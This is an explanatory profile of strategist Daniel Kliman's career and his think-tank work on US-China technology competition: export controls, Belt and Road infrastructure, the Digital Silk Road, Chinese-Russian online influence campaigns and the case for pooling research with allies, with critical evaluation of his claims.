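# Daniel Kliman on technology alliances and competition with China

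## Who is Daniel Kliman, and what strategy toward China did he help to write?

Daniel Kliman is an American strategist who works on Asia, US alliances and competition with China. He has worked in think tanks, the Defense and State departments, the Navy Reserve and an aerospace startup. Since October 2025 he has been a senior vice president of the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), a Washington think tank focused on relations between America and Europe. He did his work most directly about China and technology from 2017 to 2020 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. He and his colleagues there argued that the United States could not stay ahead of China in technology alone and would have to pool research, money and trade restrictions with its allies. They also warned that China was gaining influence abroad through infrastructure, telecoms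 networks and online campaigns. Most of this work has several authors. It covers artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several contested technologies, along with computer chips, mobile networks and quantum computing.

### A career between think tanks and government

Kliman studied political science at Stanford and earned a doctorate in politics at Princeton. By 2010 he was a visiting fellow at CNAS. In a *Washington Times* article that August, Kliman (2010) proposed an idea he kept, a "grand bargain" in which rising democracies would help uphold the international order and get a greater say in running it. He then spent three years at GMF, where, according to CNAS's *Dr. Daniel Kliman*, he began a line of research on emerging powers and created the Young Strategists Forum, a course on Asian geopolitics for future leaders from the United States, Japan and other democracies.

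In *Fateful Transitions*, his main scholarly book, Kliman (2014) asked how democracies react when another country grows strong enough to rival them. He drew on power transition theory, which holds that war becomes likelier as a challenger catches up with the leading state, and on democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies hardly ever fight one another. He concluded that the reaction depends on how the rising country governs itself, because an open political system seems less threatening to other democracies than a closed and secretive one. Kliman compared Britain's embrace of America's rise in the early twentieth century with its confrontational stance toward autocratic Germany, then examined American mistrust of the Soviet Union and how the United States and Japan dealt with China. Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who endorsed the book, thought the finding potentially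 troubling for China's relations with the democracies.

If the thesis holds, American mistrust of China will last as long as the Communist Party governs in secret, and diplomats can't resolve it by clearing up misunderstandings. But the historical cases are few, and they differ in more than type of government. Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea from Britain, while the United States was an ocean away, so geography could explain much of the contrast.

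Around the time the book appeared, Kliman went to the Pentagon, where he spent three years as senior adviser for Asia integration and was the principal Asia expert on the Third Offset strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's advantage in numbers or position. Nuclear weapons offset larger Soviet armies in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft did so from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had accurate long-range missiles of their own, so Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, began to look for a third lead, chiefly in autonomous machines, AI and closer teamwork between people and computers. According to CNAS (2019), Kliman's work included defence innovation involving allies and partners, which became the subject of much of his later writing.

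Kliman returned to CNAS as a senior fellow in August 2017; the press release by Urwitz (2017) listed "securing America's innovation edge" among his subjects. On 22 May 2019 CNAS announced that he would replace Patrick Cronin as director of its Asia-Pacific Security Program, later renamed the Indo-Pacific Security Program. In these years he co-wrote reports on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He also co-wrote *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* and *Dangerous Synergies*, a study of Chinese and Russian influence operations online whose co-authors included Andrea Kendall-Taylor, director of the CNAS Transatlantic Security Program.

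In 2020 the Navy deployed him to its Central Command, which covers the Middle East. In September 2021 he joined Hermeus, an Atlanta startup developing aircraft to fly at five times the speed of sound, as director for national security strategy and head of its new Washington office (Hermeus, 2021). The company had just announced a $60 million partnership with the Air Force. By 26 October 2023 he was running the China Division of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda and disinformation. That day he appeared on *Chinese Information Manipulation*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), to discuss *How the People's Republic of China Seeks to Reshape the Global Information Environment* (2023), which the Global Engagement Center had issued in its own name a month earlier.

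Kliman's biography at the German Marshall Fund (GMF) gives no dates for his State Department post, but it lists civilian government service under the present administration, so he was still in government at some point after January 2025. After serving in uniform with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that year, he rejoined GMF as senior vice president for global power shifts on 1 October 2025, the day GMF announced it.

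Kliman's recent work applies the alliance argument to Europe. *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026) starts from the need for large numbers of cheap weapons that work together and use AI to find and strike targets. He notes that American investors supplied over a third of the nearly $9 billion that went into European defence technology companies in 2025, so the American and European industries are already closely linked. They could still separate, because European governments fear dependence on Washington and the allies disagree about military AI. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use AI for targeting, while most European allies have held back. Kliman proposes that the allies agree first on using AI for logistics, cyber defence and processing surveillance data, and leave lethal targeting for later. This division is weakest for surveillance data,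 because armies also process it to find their targets. China, the main subject of his work at CNAS, is not part of the paper's argument.

### Why technology moved to the centre

The most public quarrel of 2018 to 2020 was about Huawei, a Chinese maker of equipment for mobile networks. Phone companies were choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of those networks, and Huawei's equipment was cheap, capable and already in use in many countries. American officials argued that the Chinese government could compel the company to spy or disrupt service. Huawei said it would do neither. Australia shut it out of 5G in August 2018. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which barred American firms from selling it controlled goods without a licence. Britain allowed the company a limited role in January 2020 and reversed the decision in July. The United States had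 no large maker of 5G radio equipment, and the main alternatives to Huawei were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. American officials therefore needed allies both to refuse Huawei and to supply the replacement.

Congress had meanwhile strengthened two older tools, investment screening and export controls. A government committee known as CFIUS screens foreign investments in the United States for security risks. It had mostly examined deals that gave a foreigner control of an American company, but the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended its reach to some minority stakes in firms with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Export controls require a government licence to sell or share listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the controls on commercial goods a permanent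 legal basis and required officials to look for emerging technologies that belonged on the list.

Such controls were harder to apply because of military-civil fusion, a Chinese government policy that encourages technology, staff and money to move between civilian and military organisations. American law generally barred sales to the Chinese military, but Ratner, Kliman and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Rising to the China Challenge* that civilian bodies with close military ties could still buy American products legally. AI makes this problem worse, because the same image-recognition software can sort warehouse stock or drone footage.

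### The assessment for Congress

Congress ordered that assessment in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which also contained the two laws of 2018. It wanted an independent account of the conditions the military would need in the Indo-Pacific to carry out the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon document that had put rivalry between states ahead of terrorism. CNAS published the result in December 2019. Ely Ratner, its director of studies, was the first of thirteen authors and Kliman the second, and six more junior colleagues contributed. The group interpreted its mandate broadly, making nearly one hundred recommendations on military forces, technology, economics, diplomacy, ideology, digital freedom and the recruitment of skilled people.

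Ratner and colleagues thought that the military balance in Asia might tip toward China by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that in some scenarios the United States might already be at a disadvantage. But they expected the contest to be less military than the one with the Soviet Union, and they thought most of the American response should be domestic, through research, education and immigration. The rest depended on other countries, because China's army and home market had become too large for the United States to counter alone. They conceded that uncontested American dominance in Asia was no longer achievable. They also predicted that any explicitly anti-China alliance would fail, because countries in the region see China as an economic opportunity and cannot move away from it. They favoured separating the American and Chinese economies only in selected areas, because they thought a complete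 separation would cost Americans too much.

This reasoning depends heavily on the authors' claim that sharper competition in the near term would make Asia more stable later. They believed that the erosion of American advantages had allowed China to be assertive, and that restoring those advantages would make it less so. A sceptic would expect the opposite, because each new American restriction would give Chinese leaders another reason to arm and to build up their own suppliers. The authors saw this danger, since they made their forecast conditional on a US policy "sophisticated enough to avoid a counterproductive rivalry", but they did not explain how to recognise such a policy in advance.

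### Its advice on technology, AI and allies

The strategy called for raising federal spending on research and development from about 0.7 percent of national output in 2018 back to its 1976 level of about 1.2 percent. It also set a target of 4 percent for public and private research spending combined by 2030, up from 2.8 percent in 2017. South Korea and Israel already spent more than 4.5 percent.

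For AI at home, they proposed fairly modest measures: a government subcommittee on standards and measurement, regular forecasts of the field's direction, and more public datasets and cloud computing for university researchers, who could not match companies' spending. They were more forceful about chips, which provide the great computing power modern AI needs. China depended on imported chips, and to make its own it would have to import chipmaking equipment. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the market for that equipment. Ratner and colleagues therefore recommended broad restrictions on selling it to China, matched by Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore, while controls on the chips themselves should stay "rare and targeted". They ranked this among the most important steps for protecting the American edge in AI.

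The industry objected that sales in China pay for American research, so losing them would slow the very companies the controls were meant to protect. Kliman and his co-authors accepted that profits would fall, called this a necessary expense, and wanted federal research money to help fill the gap, but they did not estimate its size. They also described China as equal to or ahead of the United States in AI, then a few pages later wrote of an American edge in AI that needed protecting. The two statements are consistent only if that edge was in hardware, which the controls targeted.

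Controls on machines would take years to have an effect, so Kliman and his co-authors wanted quicker measures against the transfer of technology to the Chinese military. They asked for a longer Entity List of firms with military ties and for a new kind of export control, based on how the buyer in China intended to use a product, to address surveillance and human rights abuses. They proposed refusing student and exchange visas to anyone whom the Chinese military employed, funded or sponsored. They also insisted that foreign talent was an American strength, and recommended raising the cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers and removing it for holders of advanced degrees.

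The technology chapter covers allies because a restriction by one country fails if China can buy the same thing from another. Kliman and his co-authors proposed a standing group of advanced democracies to coordinate research, supply chains, technical standards and export controls. Its core would include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They also recommended an "alliance innovation base" for developing new technology together and a shared consortium for building chip factories, which would cost $10 billion to $20 billion each.

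This is hard to reconcile with their warning against an anti-China alliance, because Beijing would see a club of democracies that withholds chip-making machines from China as exactly that. Kliman and his co-authors partly eased the contradiction by asking different things of different countries. Rich democracies would share the controls. India, Indonesia and Vietnam would get exemptions from American sanctions on buyers of Russian arms, provided they used the weapons to balance against China, and Southeast Asian states would get help monitoring their own waters. The co-authors also advised Washington to use tariffs sparingly against allies and to keep talking with China about norms for AI.

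### What Kliman can take credit for

No chapter of the assessment is signed, so outsiders cannot tell which recommendations were Kliman's. He was second author and headed the Asia program, which suggests that he played a large part in the whole assessment. The emphasis on innovation with allies matches his work at the Pentagon, but several co-authors were at least as likely to have written the technology chapter. Paul Scharre directed the CNAS technology program and Martijn Rasser was a senior fellow in it. Elizabeth Rosenberg, Peter Harrell and Daleep Singh worked on economics and sanctions, and Susanna Blume and Chris Dougherty on defence. Rush Doshi and Eric Sayers belonged to Kliman's own program. Richard Fontaine, the chief executive, and Loren DeJonge Schulman were also among the thirteen authors. When the German Marshall Fund announced Kliman's return, it stated that his work had shaped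 how the United States adapted its alliances. This praise comes from an employer and is hard to check when work is written by so many people.

Several of the thirteen got the chance to act on their advice after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Ratner became assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs. At the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, Doshi handled China, Harrell worked on international economics, and Singh was a deputy national security adviser. Rosenberg became an assistant secretary of the Treasury, and Blume ran the Pentagon office that assesses the cost of weapons programmes. Kliman joined Hermeus in September 2021 and was at the State Department by October 2023.

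## How did Kliman say China gains influence abroad?

While CNAS was preparing its assessment for Congress, Kliman was also studying what China did in other countries. He said China gained influence through the ports, railways, power plants and telecoms networks that Chinese firms built abroad, and through state media and social media. He wrote far more about infrastructure than about media.

### Ports, loans and politicians

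*Power Play* (Kliman and Grace, 2018) sets out the infrastructure argument at length. Kliman and Abigail Grace, who had come to CNAS from the National Security Council staff, interviewed officials, executives and journalists in Japan, Europe, India and the Gulf. They cited an estimate that Belt and Road construction and investment totalled around $340 billion from 2014 to 2017. They thought the programme's main purpose was still domestic, since it gave industries with spare capacity something to build and connected China's outlying provinces to foreign markets.

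But it also brought influence, in several ways. A port built for container ships can also handle warships. In Djibouti, China built a commercial port and then obtained a military base nearby. A government that borrows more than it can repay may have to make concessions, and its successors inherit the debt. Bribes can win over politicians. In a crisis, a company that runs foreign ports could leave a rival country's cargo on the dock.

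Kliman and Grace conceded that the need for infrastructure was real and that most Chinese projects were probably not economic failures, so they advised against opposing the Belt and Road outright. They said the United States and its allies should instead compete for the projects that mattered militarily, agree on an international standard for good infrastructure and train foreign officials to read Chinese contracts. They also wanted the State Department to use AI to scan local news and social media for signs of anger at Chinese investment, so that diplomats could act quickly.

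Their model of American success was an oil refinery project in Uganda, which an American-Italian consortium had won over a Chinese one in April 2018. The winning consortium never raised the money for the refinery. Its agreement lapsed in 2023, and Uganda turned to an investor from the United Arab Emirates.

### Grading ten projects

In April 2019 Kliman and three co-authors turned these complaints into a test that a government or journalist could apply to any project. *Grading China's Belt and Road* (Kliman, Doshi and colleagues, 2019) has seven criteria, each with its own questions. The State Department paid for the research. The table applies the criteria to a Chinese-financed dam in Ecuador and a Japanese-financed wharf in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Kliman and his co-authors presented the wharf as an example of a better way to build.

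| Criterion | Main questions | Coca Codo Sinclair dam, Ecuador | Port Vila wharf, Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Will China own, lease or run it for a long time? | Fails: a Chinese state firm held 89 percent of the venture that won the contract | Passes: Vanuatu took over the wharf in 2018 |
| Transparency | Are the companies, terms and progress public? | Fails: the loan required a Chinese main contractor, which ruled out open bidding | Passes: Japan's aid agency published the loan terms |
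| Finance | Are there repayment problems, big overruns or doubts about profit? | Fails: a $1.7 billion loan at 7 percent, and a final cost of $2.8 billion | Passes: a main interest rate of 0.55 percent, with 40 years to repay |
| Local benefit | Do local people get work, skills, access and a fair share of profits? | Fails: unsafe working conditions, floods downstream and no useful output | Passes: more than 200 local workers and more room for cargo |
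| Geopolitical risk | Does it endanger telecoms security, invite Chinese forces or limit other partnerships? | Passes | Passes |
| Environment | Did anyone study the effects and listen to local concerns? | Fails: planners ignored warnings about a nearby volcano and outdated water data | Passes: an additional impact study and a monitoring plan |
| Corruption | Is bribery common in the country, or alleged in the project or against the company? | Fails: a high-risk country, with a former vice president under investigation | Passes: a moderate-risk country and no allegations |

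The dam failed six tests. A port at Kyaukpyu in Burma failed all seven, and a group of coal plants in Pakistan failed five. Four projects failed four tests each: a space station in Argentina, a facial recognition system in Zimbabwe, a gas pipeline through Tajikistan and a second wharf in Vanuatu, which a Chinese company built at Luganville. Railways in Hungary and Indonesia and a port terminal at Haifa in Israel failed three each.

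The checklist is useful for an official in a small finance ministry who needs to know what to ask before signing. It is weaker as evidence about the Belt and Road. Kliman and his co-authors chose ten little-known projects to cover different regions and types of infrastructure, so the fact that all ten failed on at least one point doesn't show how common the problems are. They also graded only one non-Chinese project for comparison.

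They were also harder on Chinese projects. Port Vila passed on finance although it cost about 13 percent, or $10 million, more than the $76 million first estimated. Indonesia's railway failed partly because its cost had risen about 7 percent, from $5.5 billion to $5.9 billion. They also doubted that ticket sales would cover the railway's costs, and were right to worry, since it opened in 2023 at more than $7 billion and Indonesia has since sought easier terms on the debt. The dam failed on sovereignty because of who built it, though the criterion concerned who would own or run it. They also called the dam "essentially inoperable", but it has supplied a large share of Ecuador's electricity since 2016, despite thousands of cracks in its steelwork.

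The comparison is most convincing on loan terms. Kliman and colleagues noted that a Chinese loan to Vanuatu in 2018 charged 2 percent over 20 years, compared with Japan's 0.55 percent over 40 years. Poor countries can have better projects if a rich country subsidises them, which is a good argument for the United States and Japan to spend more.

### Does China set debt traps?

In *China's Power Play* (CNAS, 2019), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 June, Kliman said that debt, secret contracts and corruption hurt host countries but were often "strategic assets" for the Chinese government. He therefore considered its promises of reform mostly public relations. He also counted the spread of the phrase "debt trap diplomacy" as an American success.

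The phrase suggests that China lends in order to seize what the borrower can't pay for. Kliman and Grace relied on the case of Hambantota, a Sri Lankan port leased to a Chinese state company for 99 years in 2017, which they wrongly described as a swap of debt for equity. Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire, who study Chinese business abroad, explained in *The Atlantic* in 2021 that the company paid $1.1 billion in cash, that Sri Lanka added the money to its foreign reserves, and that it still owed China the loans for the port. Most of Sri Lanka's debt problem came from other borrowing. In 2019 the research firm Rhodium Group reviewed forty renegotiations of Chinese debt and found that lenders rarely took assets and usually forgave some debt, postponed payments or refinanced.

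Kliman's complaint about secrecy has better support. In *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. Many required the borrower to keep information confidential or gave the lender a claim on bank accounts that the borrower had to keep funded. Nearly three-quarters kept the debt out of joint renegotiations with other creditors. Such terms give Chinese lenders a strong bargaining position when a borrower has trouble repaying, even if nobody planned for that to happen.

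Kliman and colleagues predicted that China would not fundamentally change its approach and would adapt mainly by turning to digital projects. China did turn to digital projects, but its lending changed more than they expected. In *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, CNAS researchers Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) found that China's two big state policy banks cut their Belt and Road lending by 86 percent between 2016 and 2024. Commercial banks filled the gap, and private companies, which had been minor investors in 2020, accounted for nearly 60 percent of the investment by 2023.

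### Three claims about the Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road is the part of China's Belt and Road programme that covers telecoms networks, undersea cables, payment systems and city surveillance. In *The Low Road* (2019), Kliman, Kara Frederick and Ely Ratner considered what it meant for people in fragile democracies and under authoritarian governments. Kliman made his main case that October in a CNAS policy brief, *Why the United States Needs a Digital Development Fund*. He thought Washington was preoccupied with keeping Huawei out of rich allies' 5G networks and was neglecting the developing world.

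His first claim was that China's economy would gain at America's expense. Chinese firms that supply a country's phones and networks can shape its technical standards to favour their products, and they get new kinds of data for China's AI industry. The best example of the data claim is Zimbabwe, where CloudWalk, a Chinese startup, agreed to build a national facial recognition system. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that CloudWalk obtained the country's database of faces and used it to improve its algorithms, which had been trained mostly on Han Chinese faces. That is an advantage in one product, but it doesn't show that data from abroad matters much to Chinese AI as a whole.

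The commercial claim is stronger, though it has limits. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion outside China in 2024 and spent about half that much on research worldwide. But American firms hold 70 percent of the global cloud market, and American and allied firms built over 90 percent of the world's undersea cables.

Kliman argued that poorly secured Chinese equipment could expose allied networks to spying, which would make it harder for American troops to share information with those allies. He also argued that, over the long term, some developing countries might become off-limits to American forces. The concern about spying is well founded. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite the African Union, whose staff discovered in 2018 that its Chinese-equipped headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night for more than five years. The CNAS brief cited only a public comment by a Defense Department official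 at a CNAS conference to support the claim about lost military access.

When Chilukuri and Scanlon did fieldwork in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, some officials told them they didn't care whether the Chinese were listening. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had made Washington's warnings look self-interested.

Lastly, Kliman argued that China was making repression easier. He predicted that strong dictatorships would become more intrusive, weak ones would last longer, and shaky democracies would be tempted to censor. At least 80 countries have since adopted Chinese surveillance technology, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, helped Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela build an identity system that tracks welfare payments, social media use and voting history. But Chilukuri and Scanlon add that the effect depends on how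 a government uses the equipment and on the laws that restrain it.

In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Bulelani Jili (2026) objects that arguments of this kind focus on the seller and neglect the buyer. He points to Kenya, where gunmen from the Islamist group al-Shabaab killed dozens of people in a Nairobi shopping mall in 2013. The government wanted a quick and visible response. Huawei offered cameras, facial recognition and command centres, and a Chinese state bank offered the loan. Jili thinks many governments buy for similar reasons and see American warnings as driven by geopolitics, especially since Western and Israeli firms sell spyware too. He finds little evidence that systems like Huawei's reduce crime or terrorism.

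Jili's account differs from Kliman's more on the explanation than on the danger. He agrees that governments can turn the cameras on protesters, and that Kenya's hurried loan weakened competition and transparency, two problems that Kliman's checklist covers. But his account is an argument against a policy made up mostly of warnings. Kliman saw that problem too, and wrote that presenting American digital aid as anti-Chinese would put off many countries and that the United States had to offer them something to buy.

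### The Digital Development Fund

What he wanted to offer was credit. American equipment might be better and safer, Kliman argued, but poor countries often choose on price, and Chinese firms had state money behind them. In *Power Play* he and Grace had suggested a joint fund with Europe and Japan under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. By June 2019 he was asking Congress for an American fund, and in October he published a design with these features:

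- It would be a standalone agency, because digital projects would get lost among other priorities inside an existing one.
- It would support everything from telecoms equipment and undersea cables to online payments and smart cities.
- It would offer companies lines of credit, which would stretch further than grants at a time when Congress was unlikely to approve a large new budget.
- It would favour projects of strategic value, vetted with the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and require companies to promote aims such as women's empowerment.
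- It would prefer American companies but admit allied ones, notably in 5G, within a consortium that had some American corporate presence.
- Its chief executive would serve a fixed term, under a board drawn from government, business and civil society.

The allowance for allied firms was sensible because there was no big American 5G supplier. The vetting was riskier because a fund that consults intelligence agencies about which cables to finance would confirm the suspicion that American digital aid is a security programme.

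Congress never created the agency. It enlarged existing ones instead. The most important is the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which lends to, insures and buys shares in projects in developing countries. It opened at the end of 2019 with a ceiling of $60 billion. In December 2025 Congress raised the ceiling to $205 billion and extended the agency's authority to 2031. The Export-Import Bank finances American exports and has a special programme for industries that compete with China. The State Department runs a five-year, $500 million fund for secure networks and chip supply chains, and a separate fund for countering Chinese influence. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad.

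Chilukuri and Scanlon put Chinese export credit at $39 billion, still far above the $2.7 billion from the United States in 2022. They would merge the DFC, the Export-Import Bank and several smaller bodies into one agency, which is nearly the reverse of Kliman's remedy. Both proposals respond to the complaint that nobody in Washington is clearly in charge of this work. A merged agency would have the larger balance sheet, but digital projects would again have to compete with roads and mines for attention.

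### Chinese and Russian campaigns online

Kliman took up the second channel in *Dangerous Synergies*, a May 2020 CNAS paper he wrote with Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Kristine Lee, Joshua Fitt and Carisa Nietsche. They found no concrete evidence that China and Russia explicitly coordinated their information operations, but argued that the two countries' operations strengthened each other in three ways.

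- Russian campaigns make people distrust their institutions and elected governments, which leaves them more open to Chinese claims that authoritarian rule works better.
- Chinese and Russian diplomats and state media repeat each other's stories, so each story reaches more people and seems to have more than one source.
- In international organisations the two governments jointly promote rules that make censorship and state control of the internet look normal.

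The argument about repeated stories is easy to check because the broadcasts and posts are public. The argument about distrust is much harder to check because it depends on the same people seeing both campaigns, and on the Russian material changing how they respond to the Chinese material. The CNAS authors had not measured this. They asked the National Science Foundation to pay for research on how online interference affects citizens, and called the lack of such research a "critical knowledge gap".

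They forecast that China and Russia would coordinate more closely, with Russia concentrating on Europe and the United States while China worked on developing countries. They also expected each country to use the other's platforms, including popular Chinese apps, and the two to jointly develop "viral" apps that collect data on people in democracies.

They proposed making the public harder to fool through digital literacy courses for adults, with a small tax rebate for attending, and labels on state-sponsored posts. To improve cooperation among democracies, they proposed exercises in which officials from the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and Australia would act out a joint Chinese-Russian campaign. They also wanted to provide better information through grants for independent Chinese- and Russian-language journalists and loans for American media companies expanding into poorer countries.

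The last part of the proposed response was deterrence. The United States would quietly warn China and Russia that it could retaliate, for instance by showing that it could access their elites' personal data or by spreading facts about corruption in both countries. This is in tension with the paper's support for international norms against online influence campaigns. Spreading true information differs from spreading lies, but threatening to expose officials' private data resembles the conduct those norms are meant to stop.

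### How closely do the two countries cooperate?

Early evidence showed imitation more clearly than joint planning. The Asan Forum described a burst of nearly 50,000 tweets with pro-China hashtags in Italy in March 2020. Automated accounts, or bots, of the kind associated with Russian campaigns produced nearly half of the tweets under one hashtag and more than a third under another. But anyone can run bots, so their use doesn't prove that China learned from Russia. *Mendacious Mixture* (Kendall-Taylor, January 2021) described a "loose tactical division of labor", with Chinese and Russian state media echoing each other's criticism of the United States.

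In December, VOA (2021) reported on a study that stressed the differences between Russia's and China's pandemic campaigns. Russia used the crisis, like earlier ones, to inflame quarrels inside other societies. China borrowed some Russian tools, but chiefly to make its own record look better and to spread conspiracy theories around the world.

Stronger evidence of cooperation came from leaks. In December 2022 *The Intercept* published details of a July 2021 agreement between Chinese and Russian officials to exchange news items, share digital media strategies and produce television programmes together. In April 2023 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported on leaked records of meetings in 2017 and 2018 at which the two countries' internet regulators traded advice on censorship. So some explicit coordination existed before *Dangerous Synergies* appeared, and more followed soon after. This coordination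 concerned state media and internet control, and the leaks did not show the two governments running fake accounts together.

The other forecasts were less accurate. TikTok, the most popular Chinese-owned app abroad, stopped accepting new videos from Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. China also targeted rich democracies itself rather than leaving them to Russia. In August 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts from a Chinese network that had targeted the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and Taiwan. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects China and Russia to keep cooperating because both want to weaken Western influence, though their strategies and priorities may differ. *Testing the Limits*, a July 2026 study by Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, includes a chapter on Angola, where they see China and Russia both reinforcing authoritarian rule. The two governments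 could do this separately by helping the same rulers.

### The American offices that closed

Much of the advice in *Dangerous Synergies* needed government staff to carry it out, and most of the relevant offices have since closed. The Global Engagement Center, where Kliman had run the China Division, shut on 23 December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse. The State Department moved some of the center's work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force that February. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which brought together intelligence on foreign influence campaigns, and give its remaining duties to other offices.

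Rubio and other Republicans accused the State Department's offices of helping to censor Americans, pointing to grants for groups that rated the reliability of American news sites. Defenders answered that the Global Engagement Center's job was to expose foreign campaigns and that it had no power to remove anyone's posts. The closures went well beyond stopping the disputed grants. Kliman had also asked Congress in 2019 to rebuild the functions of the US Information Agency, which explained American policy to foreign audiences during the Cold War. In March 2025 Trump ordered the agency that oversees Voice of America, the government's main international broadcaster, cut to the minimum the law required.

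## Why did Kliman think the United States needs allies to compete in technology?

Kliman thought that warnings about China would not win over developing countries unless Washington also had something to sell them. He reasoned similarly about America's rich allies. *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020) proposed that the United States and its allies form a community to develop technology together and protect it from China. Kliman wrote it with Ben FitzGerald, an investor who had worked on weapons buying at the Pentagon, and Kristine Lee and Joshua Fitt, who belonged to Kliman's program at CNAS.

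Kliman argued that China's size was giving it an advantage in the inputs to innovation, such as money, people and data, and that the United States could offset this only by adding its allies' resources to its own. The United States also needed its allies to restrict what China could buy or copy, because otherwise China would get from them what it could no longer get from American firms. But restrictions cost money, so most allies would not adopt them unless Washington offered something in return.

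### Is China too big for the United States alone?

Kliman and colleagues compared the two countries on several measures, then added the allies. Most of their figures date from 2014 to 2019.

| Measure | China | United States | With allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Second in the world, and above Japan, Germany and South Korea combined | About $500 billion a year | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) outspends China "by more than 250 percent" |
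| Venture capital | Over $100 billion in recent years | Over $100 billion in recent years | Europe and Israel add nearly $30 billion (2018) |
| Internet users | About 840 million | Under 300 million | 1.5 billion |
| New doctorates in science and engineering (2014) | 34,000 | 40,000 | Over twice as many doctoral candidates as China |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (2016) | 4.7 million | 569,000 | No figure |

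The United States was still level or ahead on several of these measures, so part of the Chinese advantage was still only predicted. The big American internet companies were worth more than twice as much as their Chinese rivals. Kliman and his colleagues expected China to pass the United States in research spending before 2030, and it did in 2024.

The venture capital figures are weak evidence that the United States needs allies. It already matched China without them, and the lead that Chinese companies took in one quarter of 2018 was brief, as the authors suspected. Counting internet users is a poor way to measure data, because American companies collect it worldwide. Facebook alone had over two billion users. The 1.5 billion users in the allied countries also live under many different privacy laws, and nobody pools their data.

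Kliman and colleagues were somewhat reassured about the quality of American research because other scientists cited American papers more often than Chinese ones. But this evidence was already becoming outdated. According to Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending*, China overtook the United States in 2019 in its share of the most-cited 1 percent of papers. Kliman and colleagues could hardly have known this, because citations take years to accumulate.

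### Counting the research money again

The claim about research spending is the most important one, but it is misleading. Read literally, "by more than 250 percent" means that the OECD spent over three and a half times as much as China. The chart beside the claim stops at $1.4 trillion, which fits two and a half times much better. The OECD total also includes the United States, so it doesn't show what the allies add. Some of the other members aren't formal allies either. Kliman and colleagues counted formal US treaties with 27 of the 35.

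In 2024, the latest year with comparable figures, OECD members spent an estimated $2.3 trillion (OECD, 2026). The United States accounted for $1 trillion, the European Union for $0.6 trillion and other members for $0.7 trillion. Hourihan reported in *It's Official*, using the same data, that China spent $1.03 trillion, slightly more than the United States' $1.01 trillion. The OECD therefore spent about 2.2 times as much as China, or about 1.25 times as much without the United States.

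The margin is smaller if the count excludes OECD members that are neither allies nor big spenders. In WIPO estimates for 2024, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain together spent about 5 percent more than China. That total omits Canada and Australia but includes a few neutral EU countries, such as Austria and Ireland.

All these figures adjust for the fact that a dollar buys more in China. At market exchange rates, Chinese spending was half the American level in 2024, and the European Union alone nearly matched China's spending. The adjustment makes sense for researchers' salaries but less for imported machines. The OECD statisticians also warn that they designed the adjustment for whole economies and that revisions can be large. With their 2020 price ratios, China would still be 5 to 10 percent behind the United States.

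The trend favours China on either measure. Xinhua reported that Chinese research spending grew 8.2 percent in 2025 and reached 2.8 percent of output, passing the OECD average for the first time (*China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025*, 2026). OECD spending grew 2.6 percent after inflation in 2024, and EU spending grew 0.4 percent. If research spending in China and the OECD keeps growing at roughly these rates, China will outspend all the OECD members other than the United States combined before 2030.

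The new figures support Kliman's conclusion that the United States needs allies to outspend China, but also show that the allies' spending is shrinking relative to China's. Adding up national totals also makes the allies look more united than they are. Companies do 73 percent of the research in the OECD. They often compete and repeat one another's work, and a government can't simply assign a Korean phone maker and an American one to the same problem.

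Kliman and colleagues' better argument was that some allies make things the United States needs and lacks, such as 5G radio equipment and certain chipmaking machines. This argument doesn't depend on totals, because one such supplier may matter more than another hundred billion dollars of general research.

### Would China just go elsewhere?

The same suppliers can undo American restrictions by selling China what American firms are barred from selling. Kliman and colleagues said this was already happening, and that Beijing had responded to tighter American rules by turning to U.S. allies it considered easier targets.

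Their evidence that American restrictions had pushed China to seek technology in allied countries was thin. They cited the Chinese appliance maker Midea's purchase of a leading German robotics company, a Japanese train maker's complaint that China had copied its bullet train, a hacking campaign that had lasted twelve years, and more than 2,500 scientists whom the Chinese military had sent to foreign institutions since 2007. All of these began before Congress tightened investment screening and export controls in 2018, so those restrictions can't have been what sent China to allied countries. The danger of a gap is real even if China had not changed course.

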